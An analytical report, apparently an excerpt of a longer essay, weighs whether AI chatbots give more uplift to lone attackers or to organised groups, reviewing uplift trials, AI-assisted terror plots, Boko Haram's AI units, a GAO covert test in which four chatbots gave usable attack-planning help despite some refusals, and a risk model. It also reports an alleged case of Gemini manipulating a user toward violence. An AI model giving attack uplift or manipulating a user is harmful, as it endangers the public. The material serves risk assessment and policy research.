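A much larger trial shows that answering hard questions is also easier than writing a complete plan. Gupta and colleagues, who work for Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people to write plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, or for smuggling nuclear material. Each participant played an assigned character, usually a lone attacker with $7,500. Some had an unreleased AI model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

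Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in new plans and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon later changed the model, and in a retest it no longer gave material uplift with radiological plans either.

The graders judged the AI's teaching as good as an expert's in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 19 per cent of the biological ones. But people who had been taught well did not write materially better chemical plans than people with a search engine. A strict standard makes such a result more likely, and participants had only six hours for a first plan. An attacker who could spend months with the same AI might learn more.

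Expert grades of a plan are also fairly weak evidence. Technical specialists gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7 per cent chance of delivering the weapon, while terrorism and security specialists gave them 25 per cent, and nobody could test which group was right.

Anthropic's trials found larger gains. Gupta and colleagues' review lists a 2025 trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials measured gains among novices in acquiring biological weapons. Each condition had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually able volunteers could have changed the ratios a lot. Anthropic also ran a laboratory test with eight people that year and found no evidence of a gain.

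### Novice gains beside expert gains

Most of these trials cannot show whether novices or experts gain more, because the researchers gave AI to only one of the two.

| Trial | Task | Gain for novices | Gain for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written answers about biological threats | 0.25 points out of 10 in accuracy, not significant | 0.88 points, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | CBRN tasks | Not tested | None significant |
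| Anthropic, 2025 | Planning tasks | 1.70 to 2.53 times the score | Not tested |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | None significant in the core sequence; perhaps 1.4 times per task | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% | Not tested |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans | Material for radiological plans only | Not tested |

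There is little evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI help, and the results are inconsistent. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more. The exercises with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that Transformer reported also suggest this, since experts worked faster and novices got confused. But those exercises relied on experts probing a model, and Gupta and colleagues warn that such probing can't show how much a whole population gains. Zhang and colleagues found very large gains for novices, but compared them with experts who had no AI.

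On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices gained about 23 percentage points. Experts who started at 22 per cent would need to reach 45 per cent with AI to gain as much, and the latest models score higher than that on their own. If novices and experts both copied the model's answers, both would score about 60 per cent, and the novices would have gained more by any measure. If experts could also spot the model's mistakes, they might score higher. Nobody has published a comparison of the two groups' gains on this test, though it would be cheap to run.

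Who gains more probably depends on how much of the task the AI can complete by itself. When a question has a definite answer that the model can supply, skill matters little and novices catch up. Novices gain less when people have to ask the right question, judge the reply and then do physical work. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers do better in that situation because they can recognise wrong answers and ask precise follow-up questions. The trials therefore contain some evidence that AI substitutes for skill and some that it increases the advantage of skilled people. As models make fewer mistakes, novices should gain relatively more.

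Hong and colleagues found no sign that novices with more background in biology, more experience of AI or better nonverbal reasoning gained more from AI in the cell task. Those with better reasoning scores did better by a similar margin with or without AI. However, the comparison covered only one task, and nearly all the participants had little background in biology, so the result can't show whether people with a biology degree would gain more.

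The choice of participants can also limit what a trial shows about who gains from AI help. Gupta and colleagues left out people with no scientific training, who they thought couldn't act on the advice, and people who had completed a degree or more in the field, who they thought could already plan an attack. (For the nuclear task they set no minimum level of training.) Their reasons suit a company that wants to know whether a model creates new attackers. But the excluded groups include both Amodei's disturbed loner and the trained insider who worries many biosecurity experts.

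### What the trials leave out

Nobody can recruit people who want to commit mass murder, so every trial uses volunteers. The Massachusetts participants were mostly students who agreed to work in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those at Los Alamos were employees of a national laboratory. The typical lone attacker has no comparable record of turning up and following rules. A volunteer who plays an attacker for a day, as in Gupta and colleagues' trial, adopts the attacker's goal and budget but doesn't acquire his temperament.

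Volunteers also have better reasons to keep going than would-be bioterrorists do. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and 84 per cent of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. If would-be bioterrorists followed the pattern of Righetti's estimates, about half of those who had kept going for a month would quit by the end of the second. The trial therefore measured what novices can do when someone gives them reasons to persist. AI didn't seem to make persisting easier. Participants with AI reported about as much frustration and effort as those without it, and the written answers of Zhang and colleagues' participants expressed more frustration, but also more confidence, when they used AI.

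The effect of disorganised thinking is even harder to study, because trials screen out people who can't complete safety training or keep to a schedule, and the researchers break the work into defined tasks. Someone who is paranoid or delusional might ask the AI about the wrong things, or the AI might organise the project better than they could. The trials don't show which is more likely.

The trials also didn't test secrecy or supply in practice. Hong and colleagues provided the building, the equipment and a stock of materials to choose from. An attacker working in secret would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, and might be caught doing so. Gupta and colleagues' participants planned for these problems, but only on paper. The trials therefore overestimate how far any novice would get in reality, but they don't show whether AI would help more or less with the untested parts.

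The trials provide almost no evidence on teamwork, the factor that matters most when comparing lone actors with groups. Active Site blocked email and messaging so participants could not get human help. RAND used teams, but it compared teams that had AI with teams that didn't. A trial could give the same model to lone novices and to teams of five with different skills, and measure whether the individuals match the teams. No published study appears to have done so.

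## Attackers who have used AI

Some people who want to commit mass murder now use chatbots, and police have later read their conversations. Unlike the volunteers in trials, these attackers had real motives, budgets and weapons. But nobody can rerun an attack without the chatbot to find out what difference it made.

The fullest collection of cases is *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), a paper from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. In it, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analyse 12 violent plots in Europe and North America in which AI chatbots helped the plotters, leaving out people who used AI only to make or spread propaganda. Fifteen people took part in the plots, so at least nine plots were one person's work. Six plots ended in attacks, which left 12 people dead. All 12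 plots involved conventional weapons, and 11 have come to light since the beginning of 2025.

ICCT can only count cases in which somebody disclosed the use of AI, so the true number is probably higher. The rise since 2025 may be partly due to investigators learning to look for chatbot conversations, and it coincides with the spread of chatbots among the general public. In a hypothetical 100 plots in these countries over that time, if 30 per cent of the plotters used a chatbot regularly, about 30 plots would involve a chatbot user even if AI had helped with none of them.

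The six attacks killed an average of two people each, well above the average of 0.62 that Spaaij found for lone-wolf attacks. This doesn't show that AI made them deadlier, because police examine a killer's phone more thoroughly than the phone of someone who hurt nobody, and so are more likely to find evidence of AI use after deadlier attacks.

### What the chatbots contributed

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and the local sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build such a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information that was already public and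 had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. Livelsberger was experienced with weapons after years of military training, and the chatbot probably saved him some time.

Guy Bartkus, a civilian who opposed bringing new people into the world, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. The bomb killed him and injured four others. Federal prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program, but they also accused another man, Daniel Park, of sending him materials and staying at his home for about two weeks while the two experimented. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested the accusation.

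If the prosecutors were right, Bartkus got information from AI, and materials, companionship and practice from Park. Islamic State's remote controller gave similar help to the brothers in Sydney, who had no chatbot. Nobody can say how much the AI contributed to Bartkus's bomb, but a chatbot can't provide the kind of help he reportedly got from Park.

Attackers who use guns need less help. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal case against OpenAI over the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Insider's *Чат-боты OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI и Google выдали аудиторам Конгресса США сведения*. Uthmeier claims that the chatbot advised the suspect on preparing the attack, including his choice of ammunition. OpenAI has denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT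 gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. Even if Uthmeier is right, the suspect could have gotten the ammunition advice from a gun shop or a search engine. Advice on planning could matter more, because a beginner may not know what to search for.

The deadliest of these cases has the least evidence that AI helped the attacker. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, first at home and then at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier over messages about violence. According to press reports, some employees wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided that the messages didn't show a credible and imminent plan. After the attack, it gave the police the information and found that the attacker had opened a second account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,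 later apologised to the town.

The family of a girl wounded at the school has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan. The publicly known details of the banned account look more like leakage, in which an attacker reveals their intentions beforehand, than help with planning. Leakage is common among lone attackers, but here the attacker told ChatGPT, and OpenAI noticed. Whether companies should have to report such warnings is a policy question.

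AI can also help with planning. In May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after reportedly using a chatbot for months to prepare. The German broadcaster DW discusses the stabbing as part of a shift that year from using AI to make propaganda to using it to plan attacks. In August 2026, police arrested a teenager in Montreal who they allege may have used AI to plan a school attack, according to ICCT.

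| Attack | Weapon | Reported use of AI | Deaths, not counting the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives | Information | 0 |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Gun | Information and alleged advice on planning | 2 |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Explosives | Information | 0 |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Knife | Planning | 0 |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Guns | Messages about violence; alleged help with planning | 8 |

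The two bombers had the most to gain from AI's technical knowledge, but neither killed anyone else. The two gunmen killed ten people with weapons that take little skill to use. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the bombers might have been even less effective without AI. But in these cases, technical advice to individuals did not lead to mass casualties.

### A chatbot accused of supplying the motive

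In all five cases the attacker apparently already wanted to hurt people. In a lawsuit filed against Google in March 2026, Joel Gavalas alleges instead that the company's chatbot, Gemini, led his son toward violence. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself in October 2025 after about two months of intense conversations with Gemini. According to the lawsuit, Gemini persuaded him that it was conscious and in love with him, and that federal agents were watching him. It allegedly sent him, armed with knives, to a site near Miami's airport to destroy a truck and leave no witnesses. The truck never came, and nobody else was hurt.

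Google replied that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. No court has ruled on the father's account, which relies on selected conversations. If the account is accurate, the chatbot gave a motive and a target to someone with no known plan to attack strangers.

If chatbots push some users towards violence, they would change the share of people who attempt attacks, which most arguments about AI treat as fixed while more people gain the ability to attack. As an invented example, if 500 million people use chatbots and the conversations push one in 50 million of them towards violence in a year, that would make ten additional attackers, all ordinary users whom the police have no reason to watch. A rate that low would be almost impossible to detect in advance.

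The allegation also gives some reason to doubt the claim that a chatbot can't make its user care about a project for longer. A user who believes that a loved one has given him a mission might keep going when he would otherwise have lost interest. However, the mission in the Gavalas case allegedly concerned a truck that didn't exist. Someone that far out of touch with reality would probably do badly at a long technical project, which requires noticing what has gone wrong. A delusion like this seems more likely to lead to an attack with a knife or a gun.

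AI could also affect motives without persuading anyone in conversation. ICCT cites research suggesting that AI may create grievances, through job losses and social isolation, and new targets, such as data centres and the heads of AI companies.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Police can usually search a lone attacker's phone after he dies or goes to prison, but outsiders don't have an insurgent group's laptops. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, therefore conducted 57 interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions, one of which belongs to Islamic State. The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after operations, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

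The former members said that foreign trainers with links to Islamic State began visiting in 2023. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts, taught selected commanders how to question the chatbots and helped them when a chatbot refused to answer. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. Both factions then created AI units that included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts each unit at five to 20 people, though one former commander described a unit of 23, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*.

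Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves. They passed questions up to the unit, which consulted the AI and sent back advice. Fighters asked about captured equipment, faulty weapons, explosives, raids and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

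The unit gives the group advantages that a lone attacker using the same chatbot lacks. Novices in the laboratory trials often asked poor questions and couldn't recognise bad answers. The unit removes both problems, because a fighter who can't describe a fault properly can hand it to an engineer, who words the question and judges the reply. The group also holds territory and fights regularly, so it can test the advice and report back. If one member leaves or dies, others know how the system works.

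Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, draws a similar conclusion from his own research. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, he calls AI a "force multiplier" that is more likely to improve what groups already do than to lead to new kinds of attack. Adonijah Ndege, a reporter in Nairobi cited in Eurasia Review's *AI-Enhanced Terrorism Already Showing Up In Nigeria*, also thinks the immediate danger is an experienced organisation getting better at what it knows, rather than amateurs becoming military geniuses.

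The study's evidence is nevertheless thin in important places. *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, a review in the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, points out that the study contains no forensic evidence or records from the AI companies. Many of the claims rest on defectors' accounts, which Juelich couldn't always check against other sources. The defectors described how useful AI seemed to them, but Juelich cautions that she can't tell whether it measurably improved the group's performance. One told her that the group had received answers on everything, which is hard to take literally because others said that the chatbots sometimes refused.

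Accounts of the study also differ on how much AI made possible. ASIS International quotes a passage in which several improvements together enabled coordinated drone attacks at multiple sites that no single improvement would have allowed. HSToday reports that the study does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. HSToday's account fits the evidence better, because the interviews can't separate AI's contribution from the trainers' experience or the group's own practice.

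The interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, which covers African defence. They therefore used much weaker models than current ones. AI companies say their safeguards have also improved since then, so a newer model might offer better advice but refuse more often. The study can't show which effect is larger.

If AI made such a group even slightly deadlier, the added deaths could outnumber those individuals have caused with AI so far. Premium Times puts the insurgency's death toll at more than 35,000 in about 17 years, or about 2,000 a year. A 1 per cent increase would add about 20 deaths a year. The 12 plots ICCT counted caused 12 deaths, nearly all in about two years. The comparison is rough, partly because the insurgency's toll may include people killed by government forces, and nobody knows whether AI has raised that toll at all. But it shows why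 counting AI-assisted plots is a poor way to compare groups with individuals.

### Training for supporters elsewhere

Juelich thinks that Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other affiliates, because it shares technical skills across its branches. She expects the practice to spread beyond one group, since the rival Boko Haram faction learned about AI through separate contacts. The summary of her Lawfare article, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), describes Boko Haram as "just the start". But according to ASIS International, analysts and US officials quoted by the New York Times said that AI was unlikely to transform terrorism overnight and that terrorist organisations usually adopt technology slowly and selectively.

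Islamic State also advises people it has never met. Its media outlet Voice of Khorasan has published guidance on using AI, according to Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists' use of the internet, gained access to an online forum where Islamic State supporters were helping one another get information about weapons from chatbots.

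This makes it harder to distinguish individuals from groups. In the past decade, Islamic State's "virtual planners" coached sympathisers abroad from conflict zones through messaging apps, as the controller of the Sydney brothers did. Rueben Dass, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, says in the Inquirer article that lone actors have turned to chatbots for some of that support, though he doesn't think AI has replaced the human planners. An organisation can write one guide for thousands of readers, while a planner could coach only a few people at a time.

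People who follow such a guide still need their own motive, materials and patience. They would still count as lone actors, but the organisation would have supplied part of their skill. ICCT's collection records who took part in each plot, but researchers would have to read each attacker's messages closely to tell how many had learned to use AI from a group.

### The auditors' test

In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a hypothetical bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account, but all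 four also supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing.

GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable". Outside experts told its investigators that the proposed explosives would work and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). But one plan gave a date when its target event wasn't taking place, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

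The result depended as much on the testers as on the chatbots. GAO's investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, checked what they safely could and caught the errors. A disorganised lone attacker might have missed an error and gone on the wrong day. GAO acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. The test is therefore better evidence of what a competent small team could get from the chatbots than of what a typical lone attacker could.

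The test also had no comparison group. Anthropic questioned whether AI had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. Without that separation, the test shows that safeguards failed but not how much the failure added to the danger.

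OpenAI later gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 of the responses, and said that it generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has checked this. Earlier tests suggest that safeguards vary widely between developers. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and found that a third gave answers it considered helpful to terrorists, according to ICCT. ASIS International reports that the models in its tests refused requests based on real terrorism cases only 57 per cent of the time. One company's strict safeguards therefore do little to stop someone willing to try other models, which takes much less patience than building a weapon.

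### Why the cases can't settle who gains more

Most of the plotters in ICCT's collection were individuals, while the most systematic use of AI described so far was by an insurgent group. Much of this difference comes from where researchers looked. Few organised groups can operate openly in Europe or North America, and individuals carried out most deadly terrorist attacks there even before chatbots existed. A collection covering Nigeria, Syria and Afghanistan would probably include many more groups.

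Conversation records make the imbalance worse. Police can match a lone attacker's questions to the weapon he built, as they did with Livelsberger. For Boko Haram, Juelich had only people's memories of the AI's advice, which they had often heard second-hand. Researchers therefore know in some detail what AI told a few individuals, most of whom achieved little, but very little about what it told an organisation that kills many people.

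ICCT's figures also can't show whether AI makes plots more likely to succeed. Half of its 12 plots ended in an attack, but the collection isn't a random sample. Even if it were, with so few cases the true rate for plots of this kind could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent.

A better comparison would match attackers who used a chatbot with similar attackers who chose the same kind of weapon but didn't use one, to see whether the chatbot users took less time, made fewer mistakes or attempted something beyond their previous skill. Livelsberger, for example, would be compared with other trained soldiers, and Bartkus with other civilians who had an accomplice. This would take far more cases than anyone has collected. Until then, the trials are better evidence of what AI adds to an individual's abilities, and the interviews in Nigeria are the best public evidence of how a group might use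 it.

### Chemical and biological plots

There appears to be no publicly known CBRN attack in which AI made a decisive difference. Warnings about one are mostly based on what experts have got chatbots to say. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, written for GNET, is concerned that conversational AI could help someone who wants to carry out an attack with a toxin develop a feasible plot faster. She begins with a New York Times report that biosecurity experts had obtained strikingly detailed advice on biological attacks from publicly available chatbots, though most would-be attackers would probably ask worse questions than those experts did.

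Boko Haram's experience is a little reassuring. Some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich says the group once considered them, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Neither of its factions has acquired CBRN weapons, ADF Magazine reports, and their use of AI remains conventional. The group had money, territory, engineers and trained AI users, so access to the chatbots of 2024 evidently wasn't enough. But it may not have tried very hard, because, like Islamic State in Iraq, it already had guns and explosives that worked.

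Juelich thinks concern about chemical and biological scenarios has led people to overlook how terrorists actually use AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). She has a point about the present, since every attack described here was conventional, but these attacks can't show how likely a successful attack with a pathogen is.

The lack of a known AI-assisted CBRN plot is also weaker evidence than it looks. In START's data, which end in 2024, individuals account for only two or three CBRN events a year worldwide. At that rate, there would have been about five since the beginning of 2025. If a quarter of those individuals had used a chatbot to help, there would be only about one case to find, and police might not have disclosed it yet.

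Righetti collected private estimates that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use ricin, which would imply about 40 since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some of them may well have asked a chatbot for help. Commercial developers could search their records for them, but those records are not public and would not include people who ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

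## Risk models and expert forecasts

Trials measure skill, and attack records give some idea of how many people try, but nobody has ever caused a large epidemic on purpose, so how often this would happen has to be estimated. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, multiplies together estimates for each stage of an attack by lone actors who engineer a virus. He lists a paper by Sandberg and Nelson (2020) among the frameworks he built on. His model resembles multiplying a large number of people by the very small chance that each one attacks, except that he estimates how many people would be capable and allows some kinds of people to have a higher attack rate than others.

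### Six factors

Righetti's formula for the expected deaths in a year is:

people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

He works through it separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject, and everyone else. To count them, he starts with American degree statistics, gives older graduates less weight, leaves out people who couldn't afford the equipment, and multiplies by about four to cover the world.

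Laboratory success is the share of these people who could make a known virus about as complex as influenza, given a working laboratory and no police interference. Expert estimates vary widely. Righetti cites a panel of 12 that gave highly skilled individuals a 55 to 75 per cent chance, but the survey answers he combined imply about 11 per cent for biologists with doctorates. He settled on 20 per cent for these biologists and 1 per cent for science graduates.

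The figure for science graduates depends heavily on how long they keep trying, which Righetti is unsure about. He thinks the share who continue each time the duration doubles could be anywhere from 35 to 70 per cent. In his survey, the median respondent thought that 0.8 per cent of science graduates would succeed after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. If 1,000 graduates each worked for at least a month, his central estimates imply that about 160 would stop between the third and sixth months, 80 would stop between the sixth and twelfth, and 80 would go on for longer than a year. These groups would produce roughly 1.3, 2.8 and 5.6 successes, which together are about 1 per cent of the original 1,000. More than half of the successes would come from the 80 who continued for more than a year.

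AI could help by speeding up the work. If all 1,000 graduates could do in one month what now takes a year, about 7 per cent would succeed, or somewhat more because some would keep going. For the success rate to rise much further, AI would also have to help people who would otherwise fail however long they tried.

Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory, from getting supplies to avoiding arrest. Righetti estimates its probability only for people who would succeed in the laboratory, because they are probably more capable and determined than most. He gives biologists in this group about a two in three chance and everyone else in it about one in three.

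An attempt means at least a month of serious work in a given year towards causing an epidemic. If somebody releases a virus, Righetti estimates about a 20 per cent chance that it kills more than 10,000 people. He rounds this from 16 per cent, which he gets by multiplying a 40 per cent chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks it and an 80 per cent chance that it spreads widely. He bases the number of deaths on natural epidemics, using an average of 2.5 million and a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

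### The result

Righetti's main scenario assumes that future AI passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it must enable an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to make such a virus within three months. It must also help graduates write attack plans that national security judges rate 7 out of 9 on average, compared with the 3.5 that RAND's teams scored with the internet alone. In the Massachusetts trial, mid-2025 models came nowhere near the first result, even on three of the component tasks.

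The table shows his values before and after AI passes both tests. The last two rows multiply the rows above them.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts a year per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
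| Attacks expected in 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 2 → 44 | 0.7 → 13 |
| Share of attacks | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |

Righetti keeps operational success the same, even though the scenario includes an AI that helps with planning. He reasons that AI would let less able people succeed in the laboratory, and that these people would be worse at everything else. He assumes this roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

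He estimates a 0.15 per cent chance a year that a lone actor causes an epidemic (90 per cent interval 0.02 to 1.4 per cent). With AI coaching and no new safeguards, his estimate rises to about 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13 per cent). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Most of the uncertainty is about inputs such as the attempt rate, which raise or lower both estimates together, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't mean AI might make no difference.

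Multiplying the values in the table gives higher figures than Righetti published, about 0.17 per cent a year without AI and 1.4 per cent with it. The difference from his figures is greater for deaths, which come to about 4,300 a year without AI and 34,000 with it. He ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each factor from its range, and published the medians. When a few outcomes are far worse than the rest, the median is well below the mean. For example, a lognormal distribution that fits his range for deaths per epidemic has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. His 12,000 extra deaths a year is therefore a median, and the mean is higher.

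Six experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent with AI coaching, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates support the model only moderately, because the reviewers had first read Righetti's reasoning and a draft of his estimates. Some reviewers' 90 per cent intervals for the same factor didn't overlap.

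### Who accounts for the risk

In the model, biologists with doctorates are fewer than one in 1,000 people but account for about 70 per cent of the attacks expected without AI. With AI coaching, the expected number of attacks they carry out doubles, but their share falls to 18 per cent because attacks by science graduates and others increase much more.

Part of this shift comes from Righetti's assumption that non-experts would try twice as often once they thought they could succeed, while biologists would try no more often. Without this assumption, non-experts would still account for about 70 per cent of attacks. Three reviewers called the higher attempt rate too speculative or raised a similar objection.

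Righetti also applies the ten-point gain from the imagined trial directly to would-be attackers, although he estimates that only about a third of them would last the three months. If every group's gain in the laboratory were a third as large, non-experts would account for about 73 per cent of attacks, or 58 per cent if their attempt rate also stayed the same. Both figures are lower than 82 per cent but still a majority.

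Two misprints in his summary table make the shares hard to check. He labels operational success as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed tables and the totals show that it is the percentage who succeed. Read literally, the label implies that biologists account for only 36 per cent of attacks without AI. The summary also gives "other" people a 0.1 per cent chance of laboratory success, while the body of the report gives 0.05 per cent. He writes that he raised operational success for non-experts to 50 per cent, but his tables show 26 or 33 per cent. These last two discrepancies matter less than the label, because biologists' share without AI is between 60 and 77 per cent whichever figures are right.

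The result depends far more on how much likelier biologists are to attack than other people. Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely as science graduates and 30 times as likely as others, because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to expect success. He gives Ivins as an example. Amodei claims that ability and motive are negatively correlated, which would make biologists less likely to attack. If everyone were equally likely to attempt an attack, biologists would account for about 13 per cent of attacks without AI and 3 per cent with it. Four of Righetti's reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to extremism, and two argued that they are more likely.

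Without AI, biologists in Righetti's model would have to be about seven times as likely to attack as everyone else to account for half of the attacks. With AI coaching, they would have to be almost 35 times as likely. Someone who believes that dangerous people are concentrated among trained scientists can therefore accept Righetti's other numbers and still doubt that novices would become the main problem.

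Groups with equal shares of attacks could also cause different shares of deaths. Righetti assumes every group has the same chance of causing an epidemic and the same average death toll, but the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the chance of an epidemic would vary with training. Some reviewers expected that biologists could do 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. If an attack by a biologist killed only about five times as many people on average, biologists would account for half of the deaths even with AI coaching.

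### How often people would try

The attempt rate is the hardest factor to estimate, and Righetti's figures for it conflict. START's database includes 13 individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, about half of them apparently with a university education. This suggests that about one science graduate in 100 million makes an attempt each year. For comparison, he uses plots to assassinate American presidents to estimate a rate of about one in 400 million adults. He got a lower rate still by multiplying the number of people with beliefs that could justify an epidemic by the share of extremists who act on their beliefs.

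In an appendix, he concludes that about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. But the model uses a rate 30 times higher for science graduates, one in 33 million. Part of the difference seems to come from a slip in the main text, where he gives the rate of presidential plots as 32 per 400 million person-years. His appendix gives one per 400 million.

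If the lower rate is closer to the truth for everyone, the risk falls about thirtyfold, to roughly 0.005 per cent a year without AI and 0.035 per cent with it. The groups' shares stay the same, because they depend only on how the rates compare.

Applied to all 220 million people in the model, including those who would fail, the higher rates imply two or three attempts a year worldwide, and the lower rate implies one every four or five years. START's 13 individuals amount to about one every two and a half years, but many of them weren't trying to cause an epidemic, and the private estimates about ricin suggest that public records could miss most attempts. The higher rates therefore look high compared with the public record, but they aren't absurd.

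Attempt rates can also change quickly. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. But the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, although it might have been expected to.

AI's effect on motive could matter as much as its effect on skill. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

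### Models that include groups

Righetti's model covers cells of up to five people, so it can't compare lone actors with organised groups. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able attackers today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. That was a reasonable way to narrow a large subject, but he assumes that AI could help individuals a great deal and doesn't test this against groups. He also leaves out very large anthrax attacks, which he thinks only better-resourced groups could carry out. A 1993 US government estimate put the possible deaths from one such attack at between 130,000 and 3 million.

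His research allows a rough comparison. Rose Hadshar, who compiled case histories for him, looked for organisations that might have tried to cause an epidemic between 1970 and 2024 if modern biology had made it feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and judged that together they amounted to about 2.5 attempts. That is between four and five per century.

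The values in the table above imply that lone actors would carry out about 0.9 successful attacks per century without AI and 6.9 with it. Without AI, groups would carry out as many as lone actors if about one in five of their attempts succeeded. If AI coached lone actors, groups couldn't match them even if every group attempt succeeded, unless AI also led more groups to try. But if the lower attempt rate for lone actors in Righetti's appendix is right, groups would match AI-assisted lone actors by succeeding once in 20 attempts. The comparison therefore depends on how often lone actors try, which is the factor with the weakest evidence.

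Groups might not succeed much more often than trained individuals. The panel of 12 experts that Righetti cites gave "somewhat capable" groups a 40 to 50 per cent chance of success, less than it gave highly skilled individuals. This comparison doesn't include deaths per attack, which could still be higher for groups.

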